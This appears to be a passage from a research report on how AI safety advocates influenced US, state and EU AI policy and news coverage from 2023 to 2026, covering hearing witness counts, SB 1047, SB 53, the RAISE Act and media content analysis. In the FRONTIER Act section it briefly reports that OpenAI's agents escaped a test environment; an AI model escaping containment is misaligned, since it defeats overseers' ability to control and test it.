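| The future of journalism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Election deepfakes | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **9** | **7** |

The second hearing, with Amodei, Bengio and Russell as witnesses, shows how much it matters how witnesses are classified. Leach labels two of them as industry witnesses, but all three took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Across the six hearings, people who had warned of catastrophe made up a third of the witnesses. Leaving out the two chief executives, whose companies the rules would bind, reduces that to five of 21, or four if Marcus is also left out.

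That panel did not get senators to adopt the advocates' best-known proposal, a pause, which two of the three witnesses had publicly requested. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

### The closed forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and three colleagues hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) counted 165 guests, and *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recorded who they were. The first 108 guests included 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society group was varied, with members from both labour unions and conservative think tanks.

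Miller names all the guests at the second to ninth forums, which had 143 places in total. Five of those places (3.5%) went to easily recognisable safety advocates: Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could protect future generations. Including Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, raises the share to 5%.

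These lists offer little support to the critics who call extinction a distraction. At the fourth forum alone, at least eight of the sixteen guests worked on present harms such as discrimination, or on auditing algorithms. They included Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, and the heads of housing and computing organisations that study bias.

The eighth forum was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", safety researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The question is good evidence that the advocates' ideas had reached the Senate's agenda. But only three of the five advocates were in the room, alongside investors such as Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. The invitation gave Russell access to senators, but he also faced guests who disagreed with him. He told Miller that several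 had answered zero, almost all of them people with a financial interest in AI. He was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited them.

More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the eighth forum. Counting every guest equally therefore overstates the advocates' access.

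Schumer defended the first guest list as "balanced and diverse", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), though more than 70 artists who use AI had written to him asking to be heard. The hosts, the Senate AI Working Group, later wrote that they had aimed to include companies, academics and civil society at every forum. The guest lists for the later sessions fit that aim better than the first list did.

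### Hearings since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a full count of witnesses at AI hearings for 2025 and 2026. Several hearings suggest that safety advocates were heard less after Republicans took control of the Senate, but these hearings are not a random sample.

In spring 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on "winning the AI race". IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the witnesses as coming from infrastructure, hardware and software companies. At a House hearing that May, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute testified beside Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In a 2026 hearing described by Legis1, a news service on Congress, AI Now's Sarah Myers West "stood alone as the critical voice". Kak and Myers West, the critics at these two hearings, both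 work mainly on corporate power and present harms.

In March 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reported that the subcommittee heard from industry witnesses and deliberately turned the discussion away from doomsday scenarios.

Lawmakers can also raise the subject themselves. At a roundtable the following month, members of a congressional subcommittee took turns describing their worries about AI, and the discussion turned to existential questions, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office. A guest list cannot show whether the members had got those worries from advocates or from the news.

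Even less data exists on the international AI summits that governments have held since 2023, and nobody seems to have counted attendees by affiliation or opinion. The nearest substitute is the list of outside reviewers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment prepared for the summits. The list names 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. About seven of the 30 work mainly on severe risks from AI, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. However, Bengio chairs the report, and a chair has far more say over a text than a reviewer.

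### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

Anyone can answer a written consultation, so the responses show who made the effort to write rather than whom a politician chose. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. According to NITRD, the federal research programme that published the 10,068 responses, the request sought ideas for enhancing America's "AI dominance" and for sparing companies burdensome requirements, wording that favoured some answers over others.

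*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used Google's Gemini model to label all 10,068 comments by type of sender and by up to two of six "worldviews", one of which was "safety advocate". Carvão, a Harvard fellow, is a former IBM executive who invests in start-ups. The study discarded 485 comments as frivolous, off-topic or vague. Of the remaining 9,583, large technology companies sent 16, smaller ones and venture capital firms sent 249, and "civil society" sent 9,318, or 97%.

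The 97% figure is weak evidence about organised groups, because the category included private individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The worldview labels are also less reliable than the sender labels. In a test, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 99% of senders but only about 85% of worldviews, and both could be wrong even where they agreed.

The researchers also read 45 responses closely. They describe safety advocates as a smaller but "tightly knit" coalition, with Anthropic as its most vocal member. They include Intel, largely because it recommended building security features into hardware. Intel could want secure chips without being worried about extinction, so the coalition may be even smaller than it appears. They classed OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, as an "accelerationist" that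 wanted fewer rules. A witness classed by opinion in 2023 might therefore need a new label by 2025.

The White House published its plan in July 2025. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the plan with the comments, concentrating on about 755 from organisations. The plan met common requests for AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. It left out guidance on copyright, another common request, although nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals, the largest group of respondents, had raised the subject. It also left out common requests for a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses.

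Safety advocates did slightly better than would be expected from their numbers. The plan supported research into how AI systems work, to help people control them better, and it put more weight on export controls than most commenters did. Anthropic had asked for stronger export controls, but so had many people concerned about China.

### Three governments ask the public

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The US National Science Foundation supported their work through an institute for trustworthy AI. The American consultation, in early 2024, was about "open" models, whose inner settings anyone can download. The Australian one, in 2023, was about responsible AI, and the Colombian one, in 2024, was about a national roadmap. The table gives the main groups of respondents.

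| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 326 | 447 | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Companies | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Universities and research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Nonprofits | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Trade associations | 3% | 7% | not separate |

Australia received another 63 submissions that it did not publish. Colombia's figures are hard to compare with the others because its form asked people about their field of work and often left unclear whether they were writing for an organisation.

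The researchers found that none of the three governments showed that comments had changed its policy. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Australia gave the fullest explanation, linking public concerns to steps such as a temporary expert group on guardrails. The American agency mentioned the comments but did not say how it had used them.

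Officials who give no explanation have not necessarily ignored the public. Anonymous commenters in the American consultation strongly favoured open models, and in its report that July the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. Many safety advocates had wanted limits on the most powerful open models, so this outcome was closer to what their opponents wanted. The study did not sort respondents by their view of catastrophic risk, so it cannot show how many safety advocates took part.

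### Contact that no list records

Senators and reporters objected to the forums being private. Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Mike Capps, a chief executive who attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that privacy kept senators from performing for television, and that he saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes. Those staff may matter more than the senators because they write the bills, but they don't appear on any attendance list.

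Guests also got different amounts of time to speak, which a count of guests does not show. Several guests at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of speaking time. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, said she had no time to return to the subject of discrimination in banking.

Most contact with policymakers happens outside hearings and consultations. In *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the industry, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Lobbyists can return to the same office many times, whereas most witnesses testify once. Safety advocates also have private access to policymakers, including through fellows who work in congressional offices. A witness list for September 2023 includes Jeff Alstott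 of RAND, but it doesn't show the drafts that he and his colleagues reportedly gave the White House.

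## Whether laws and policies moved towards what advocates wanted

Between 2023 and 2026, safety groups in the United States won rules that make AI developers disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. They mostly failed to get audits, liability or licences, and they lost their main federal gain when President Trump returned to office in 2025. The European Union went further than any American government. It is much harder to tell who caused these results than who won, and political scientists have three methods for trying.

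### Three methods for measuring influence

One method is process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett set it out in their 2005 book *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*. For a clause in a bill, a researcher would look for a dated request, evidence that the bill's author saw the request before the text changed, and signs that nobody else had asked for the same thing. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that this method tends to miss influence because private lobbying leaves gaps that look like inactivity. Researchers often fill the gaps with interviews, but lobbyists may exaggerate their effect and officials may deny it.

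A second method is to ask insiders who had influence. James March called the result "attributed influence" in 1955. A survey is fairly cheap and can cover every channel of influence, including those that leave no documents, but it measures reputation for influence. Dür describes how campaign groups and business lobbyists working on European trade policy each complained about the other's power. Both sides of the AI dispute make the same complaint about each other. Nobody appears to have surveyed legislators or their staff about who shaped AI laws.

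The third method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. In its simplest form:

attainment = 1 − (distance between outcome and goal ÷ full range of options)

Suppose lawmakers can choose any level of strictness from 0 to 100. A group wants 70 and the law ends up at 65, so the distance is 5 and the score is 0.95. If the lawmakers would have chosen 65 anyway, the group had no influence but still scores 0.95. Another group wants 100 and moves the law from 20 to 50, but it scores only 0.5.

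Groups with moderate goals also score well by chance. If every outcome from 0 to 100 were equally likely, a group that wanted 50 would average 0.75 and a group that wanted 100 would average 0.5. Luck can also distort simple counts of wins and losses. If 20 groups each chose sides on five bills by tossing a coin, there would be a 47% chance that at least one picked the winning side every time.

The score also doesn't account for what happens if a bill fails, which political scientists call the reversion point. A company that wants 20 and gets a law at 50 scores 0.7. Without the law, strictness would have stayed at 0, which is closer to 20, so the company would have preferred the bill to fail. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that taking the reversion point into account changes assessments of who succeeded.

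Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, finds that scholars have begun to agree on measuring influence by preference attainment, meaning how far policy moved towards what a group wanted. Dür recommends combining methods, because preference attainment tends to overstate influence and process tracing tends to understate it.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help develop and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Action California, which campaigns on economic power. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to audits and keep the ability to shut a model down.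 The bill aimed to prevent extreme harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

Most of the industry opposed the bill from the start. In March, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce told senators that the federal government was the right body to regulate AI (CalChamber 2024). In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator wrote that vague language could "kill California tech" (both quoted in Local News Matters). Meta's and Google's opposition suggests that they did not expect the bill to protect large developers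 from competition.

Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee in a letter of 23 July that it did not support the bill but would if lawmakers made a list of changes. It mainly wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that happened, and not to judge their precautions beforehand. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so regulators might write the wrong ones into law.

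The committee amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through each change. He worked for one of the sponsors and had a reason to present the changes as improvements, but Anthropic (2024) gave its own account in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom six days later. The table compares Anthropic's six main requests with the result.

| Anthropic's request | What the August amendments did |
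|---|---|
| Before any harm occurs, punish only missing or false safety plans and imminent dangers | Limited fines to actual harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding liability | Agreed |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Agreed, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Agreed |
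| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Eased the rules for contractors only |

If the first request counts as half met and the last as unmet, Anthropic scores 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. The company gave a similar estimate when it told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

The documents also support the claim that Anthropic's letter caused some of the amendments. The letter came three weeks before them, and some details match closely. For example, Anthropic had asked that nobody who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model should count as its developer, and the new text used the same sum. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with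 Amendments from Anthropic*. Other people had asked for some of the same things, and Calvin credits start-ups as well as larger companies with the removal of the pricing rules. Even so, few claims of influence in AI policy are supported by a dated request, a matching text and an acknowledgement from the person who changed it. In this case, an AI company's influence weakened a bill that safety groups had sponsored.

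*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) mistakenly lists the checks on cloud customers among the provisions that lawmakers removed. Anthropic complained in its letter to Newsom that the checks were still in the bill, and the paper itself later describes them as one of the bill's continuing duties.

One amendment went the other way. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that in June an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protection, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter about the risks of speaking out. Vox had also just revealed how OpenAI treated departing staff. The timing is consistent with influence by the workers, the journalists or both.

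### Why Newsom vetoed it

The August amendments moved Anthropic from conditional opposition to cautious approval. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Few other opponents changed their position. On the same day that Anthropic gave this assessment, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "oppose" and said that it preferred federal regulation. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) called the catastrophic harms "theoretical" and said the bill would do real damage to California's economy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto.

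Legislators were more favourable, though their support shrank. The state Senate passed the first version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the final Senate vote was 29–9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

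Newsom said that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He had faced pressure from his own party as well as lobbying from the industry. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House, wrote to Wiener on 7 August to object (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Four days later, in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems". Lofgren and her colleagues raised several of the same objections as the companies. Nobody outside the governor's office can tell whether he listened to the companies, to the Democrats or to neither.

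In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". Newsom's stated reason for the veto looks weaker because a year later he signed a bill that, like the vetoed one, picks out models by the computing power used to train them.

### SB 53, the bill that passed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued publicly against the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published in June, recommended more disclosure by developers, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of models.

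Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added rules on disclosure and incident reports. Encode and Economic Security sponsored this bill too, along with a newer safety group, the Secure AI Project. *What They Are Saying*, published by Wiener's office, described SB 53 as enacting the expert group's recommendations. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom, without naming the bill, to ask that California treat companies as compliant if they followed federal agreements or the EU's code of practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, while trade associations remained opposed. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.

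| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Checks on large cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
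| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for fewer workers |
| Penalties | Based on the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's letter of July 2024 than to SB 1047. It largely meets five of the company's six main requests, all except the clause on liability after a catastrophe. Its 15-day reporting deadline is also the one Anthropic asked for in 2024 and didn't get. Anthropic therefore got most of what it wanted, but it is uncertain why. Lawmakers could have copied the letter, but they could also have cut SB 1047 down to the parts that had attracted the least opposition, which Anthropic had tried to identify in its letter.

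The safety groups' influence on the agenda is easier to see than their influence on the text of the law. Newsom commissioned the expert report because he had just vetoed their bill, SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Without SB 1047, California would probably not have had SB 53 in 2025. The report is hard to describe as the work of a safety network because of Li's role in it, and her group's support for disclosure let Newsom sign a bill without reversing himself.

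How successful the sponsors were depends on what they are taken to have wanted. SB 53 was close to a full win compared with what they asked for in that bill, but a partial win at best compared with the bill they had backed in 2024, since it dropped audits and the duty of care. Dür notes that groups' public positions may be strategic and differ from their real preferences. A group that asks for less after a defeat will appear more successful by this measure, even if it still wants what it wanted before.

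### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was written by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, whom an industry super PAC later spent millions to keep out of Congress. Safety groups including Encode supported it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology associations wanted a veto or rules no stricter than California's.

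Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of SB 53. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing risky models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office to oversee developers. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

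The two laws therefore count as less than two separate victories. Once California had chosen disclosure rules, industry could ask New York to adopt the same ones, and the governor used California's law as her starting point. The extra provisions that survived, such as the shorter deadline, are better evidence of what New York's advocates achieved themselves.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

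The first version of the EU's AI Act, in April 2021, covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute began urging lawmakers that year to cover these models. French, German and Italian officials later wanted codes of conduct for them instead of binding rules, and President Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, as Chun and colleagues describe.

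The final Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, who must test for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

Chun and colleagues write that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act. But the release cannot be the only reason the Act covers general-purpose AI. On 6 December 2022, six days after the release, member states agreed on a draft that already included such coverage, so they must have written most of it earlier. The institute had asked for this coverage before then, though that does not show that the institute was the cause. Many organisations wanted a binding law of some kind. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of responses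 to the EU's consultations, found that all types of groups supported some regulation and that business preferred it to be lighter.

The Act's threshold for extra duties also shows how much attainment scores depend on the choice of scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Chun and colleagues report that this was a compromise between the Commission and the European Parliament, one of which wanted 10²⁴ and the other 10²⁶. Measured in powers of ten, 25 is halfway between 24 and 26, so each side scores 0.5. Measured in operations, the outcome is far closer to 10²⁴, so the side that wanted 10²⁴ scores 0.91 and the other scores 0.09. Both scales are reasonable, since engineers tend to think in powers of ten, while a company deciding whether it can afford to train a model has to consider the cost of the operations.

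### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

In 2023, some advocates wanted the US government to license the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI did too, and he proposed a licensing agency to the Senate that May. Other companies preferred the voluntary promises they made to the White House in July. President Biden's executive order that October fell between these positions because it required reports but not licences.

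Chun and colleagues counted the order's 111 requirements by subject. Safety and security had 27, second to the government's own use of AI with 29. Bias and civil rights had nine. This gives some support to the complaint that catastrophic risk took attention from present harms, but "safety and security" also included ordinary cybersecurity, and the count doesn't measure how much each requirement matters.

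RAND's reported drafts are the main evidence that people close to the safety movement shaped the text. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020), writing from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, suggested when such efforts are likely to work. He drew on research about networks of experts in fields such as nuclear arms control. These networks persuade governments most easily when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers and agree among themselves, and when they get involved before the issue becomes partisan. Washington in 2023 met most of these conditions. Belfield also predicted that the opportunity might shrink as AI became more political.

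The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. The platform and the timing suggest that the election led to the repeal. Industry groups that disliked the order got what they wanted, but so did Trump's other supporters, so the outcome alone doesn't show that industry groups influenced it.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

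Because Congress had passed no general AI law, the states became the main source of binding AI rules in the United States. Many companies wanted a single federal law to replace state laws. Safety groups mostly opposed blocking those laws unless strong federal rules took their place.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money.

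The Senate vote was the advocates' most lopsided victory, but it is among the weakest evidence of their influence because state attorneys general, governors of both parties, children's safety campaigners and musicians' groups also opposed the clause. The coalition would still have been very large without the safety groups, and the clause would still have been defeated if 48 of the 99 senators who voted against it had switched sides.

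In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page compromise draft. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would also have written existing federal programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The draft did include the audits that safety groups had failed to get in California,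 but it would have frozen the state laws they had won.

Obernolte introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, all under one national standard. Obernolte introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. The incident may have affected the bill's timing or support, but it can't explain the audits, which were already in the June draft.

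*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September, but without a quick route to a law. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, by late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, the White House was still trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Colorado's law was being fought over in court. Colorado had passed its original law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by automated systems, so the campaign against state laws threatens people working on present harms as much as it does safety advocates.

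### Adding up the scores

These decisions can all be scored on a rough scale from 0 to 4. Step 0 is no rules, 1 is voluntary promises, 2 is compulsory disclosure, 3 is compulsory safeguards backed by audits, liability or a regulator, and 4 is government permission before a company trains or releases a model. "Opponents" are the companies and associations that resisted binding rules. The table treats voluntary promises as their goal, although some would have accepted more.

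| Decision | Advocates' goal | Opponents' goal | Outcome | Advocates' score | Opponents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 vetoed, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SB 53 signed, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RAISE Act signed, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Repeal of the order, 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

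The advocates' average score is 0.63 and their opponents' is 0.79. The advocates get half marks for the veto of SB 1047, even though it was a complete defeat for them, because the formula compares the outcome only with their goal and does not measure whether anything changed.

The attempts to block state laws don't fit on the ladder, but advocates have so far got what they wanted from Congress and their opponents have not. Scoring that as 1 for the advocates and 0 for their opponents brings both averages to 0.68. One could also count only the latest result in each place, since SB 1047 and the 2023 order were arguably just stages in longer processes. The advocates then lead by 0.75 to 0.60. With so few decisions, reasonable choices about what to count can put either side ahead.

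Another approach, paired comparison, counts only which side ended up closer to its goal in each case, with half a point each for a tie. By this method, the opponents lead 4–2 in the table. Dür points out that it penalises groups with extreme goals, even if they moved the outcome a long way. The advocates who wanted licences in 2023 are an example.

### Which decisions get studied

Every decision in the table became famous because people fought over it, and safety groups were prominent in most of those fights. Studying only such cases overstates the groups' influence. Chun and colleagues note that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. Most dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and disclosure. A researcher who looked at all the AI bills that reached Newsom's desk that season would find that the best-known one sponsored by safety groups had failed, and that lawmakers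 were busy with other concerns. The table also omits the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, because Congress has never voted on one.

Selection can hide the opponents' influence as well, since a bill that companies head off before anyone introduces it never comes to a vote.

Larger studies avoid some of these problems by choosing issues systematically. One American project identified 98 issues by asking randomly chosen lobbyists which one they had worked on most recently. According to Dür, it found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success and that business did only slightly better than other groups. A European project compared what more than 1,000 interest groups wanted with the outcomes of 70 legislative proposals, according to scilog's *The single market of interests*, a magazine article from the Austrian Science Fund, which paid for the research. *Interest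 Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) concluded that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, though it could protect its interests when there was little conflict among groups.

By that standard, a mixed record against a richer industry is fairly normal for a campaign group. A researcher could do the same kind of study for AI. At least 40 American states considered AI bills in 2024 alone, so the researcher could draw a random sample of those bills, record each group's position before the votes and score the results afterwards.

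## How much news coverage is about extinction or loss of control

Some critics say warnings about extinction have drawn attention away from harms AI already causes. News coverage is a large part of that attention, and researchers can count it. In the main counts, extinction and loss of control take up a small share of AI news and rank in the middle or lower half of the risks journalists report. Journalists also quote company executives far more often than campaigners of any kind. But all these counts stop before September 2026, when President Trump took up the subject.

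### How researchers count a topic

Content analysis means sorting texts into defined categories by fixed rules and counting them. Researchers begin by choosing outlets and dates. To capture what most readers saw, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. They skipped sites that require a subscription, such as the *New York Times*, though they acknowledge that such papers may do more to shape expert debate. The search covered the six months on either side of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It returned 15,539 articles, and 5,846 remained after they removed duplicates and pages whose text did not mention AI.

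Studies of news coverage categorize these risks differently. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries. Its "existential risks" category includes human extinction, loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons, and AI that acts against human interests. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same three researchers, covers six countries and uses a list of seven categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that list, extinction has no category of its own and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with much more ordinary faults.

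Researchers then sort the articles, either by hand or with a language model. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, recording 40 features of each. That would take too long for tens of thousands of articles, so Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for the 27-country study. The model picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarized each harm in them in one sentence, and assigned each harm to a category. It identified 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers also sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand to check the model's answers.

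Researchers who code by hand need to show that different people would make the same choices. With a rare topic, simple agreement is misleading. Suppose two coders each mark 2% of articles as being about extinction, choosing at random. They will still agree on about 96% of the articles, because both will usually answer no. A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

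Two coders who agree on 98% of articles have an alpha of only 0.49 if chance alone would make them disagree on about 3.9%. Researchers usually look for at least 0.80. Vicsek and colleagues generally exceeded that, and Allaham and colleagues reached 0.97 in the 27-country study.

Finally, the percentage depends on which articles researchers include in the total. The 27-country study found existential risks in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, or about 1,180. Those articles make up 2.8% of the full sample of 42,853. Percentages for different risks can also add up to more than 100%, because one article may mention several risks.

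### Where extinction ranks

University researchers made the four counts described so far. The only broad count for 2026 comes from CARMA, a company that sells media measurement to businesses. Its report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covers 6,006 articles that leading outlets in 45 markets published from January to June. The table gives the category in each study that comes closest to extinction or loss of control.

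| Study | Articles | Dates | Closest category | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 reporting harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risks | 7.2% | 5th of 6 |
| Allaham and colleagues, US part of the six-country study | 7,893 reporting harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% | 4th of 7 |
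| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | June 2022 to May 2023 | Mentions of artificial general intelligence | 1.9% | Not ranked |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 | July 2021 to June 2022 | Unforeseen risk, or "run-away train" | 9% | Joint 7th of the 8 commonest |
| Sanchis | 6,006 | January to June 2026 | AI beyond meaningful human oversight | 13% of risk topics | 5th of 8 |

The 27-country study is the best test of the complaint about distraction, because it measured extinction and present harms in the same articles. Economic harms such as job losses appeared in 25.3% of them, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. Discrimination, a main subject of AI ethics research, therefore got nearly twice as much coverage as extinction. Environmental harm appeared in 1.9%, about a quarter as much as extinction, so critics who worry about data centres' use of energy and water have a better case. The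 count does not show, though, that stories about extinction displaced stories about environmental harm.

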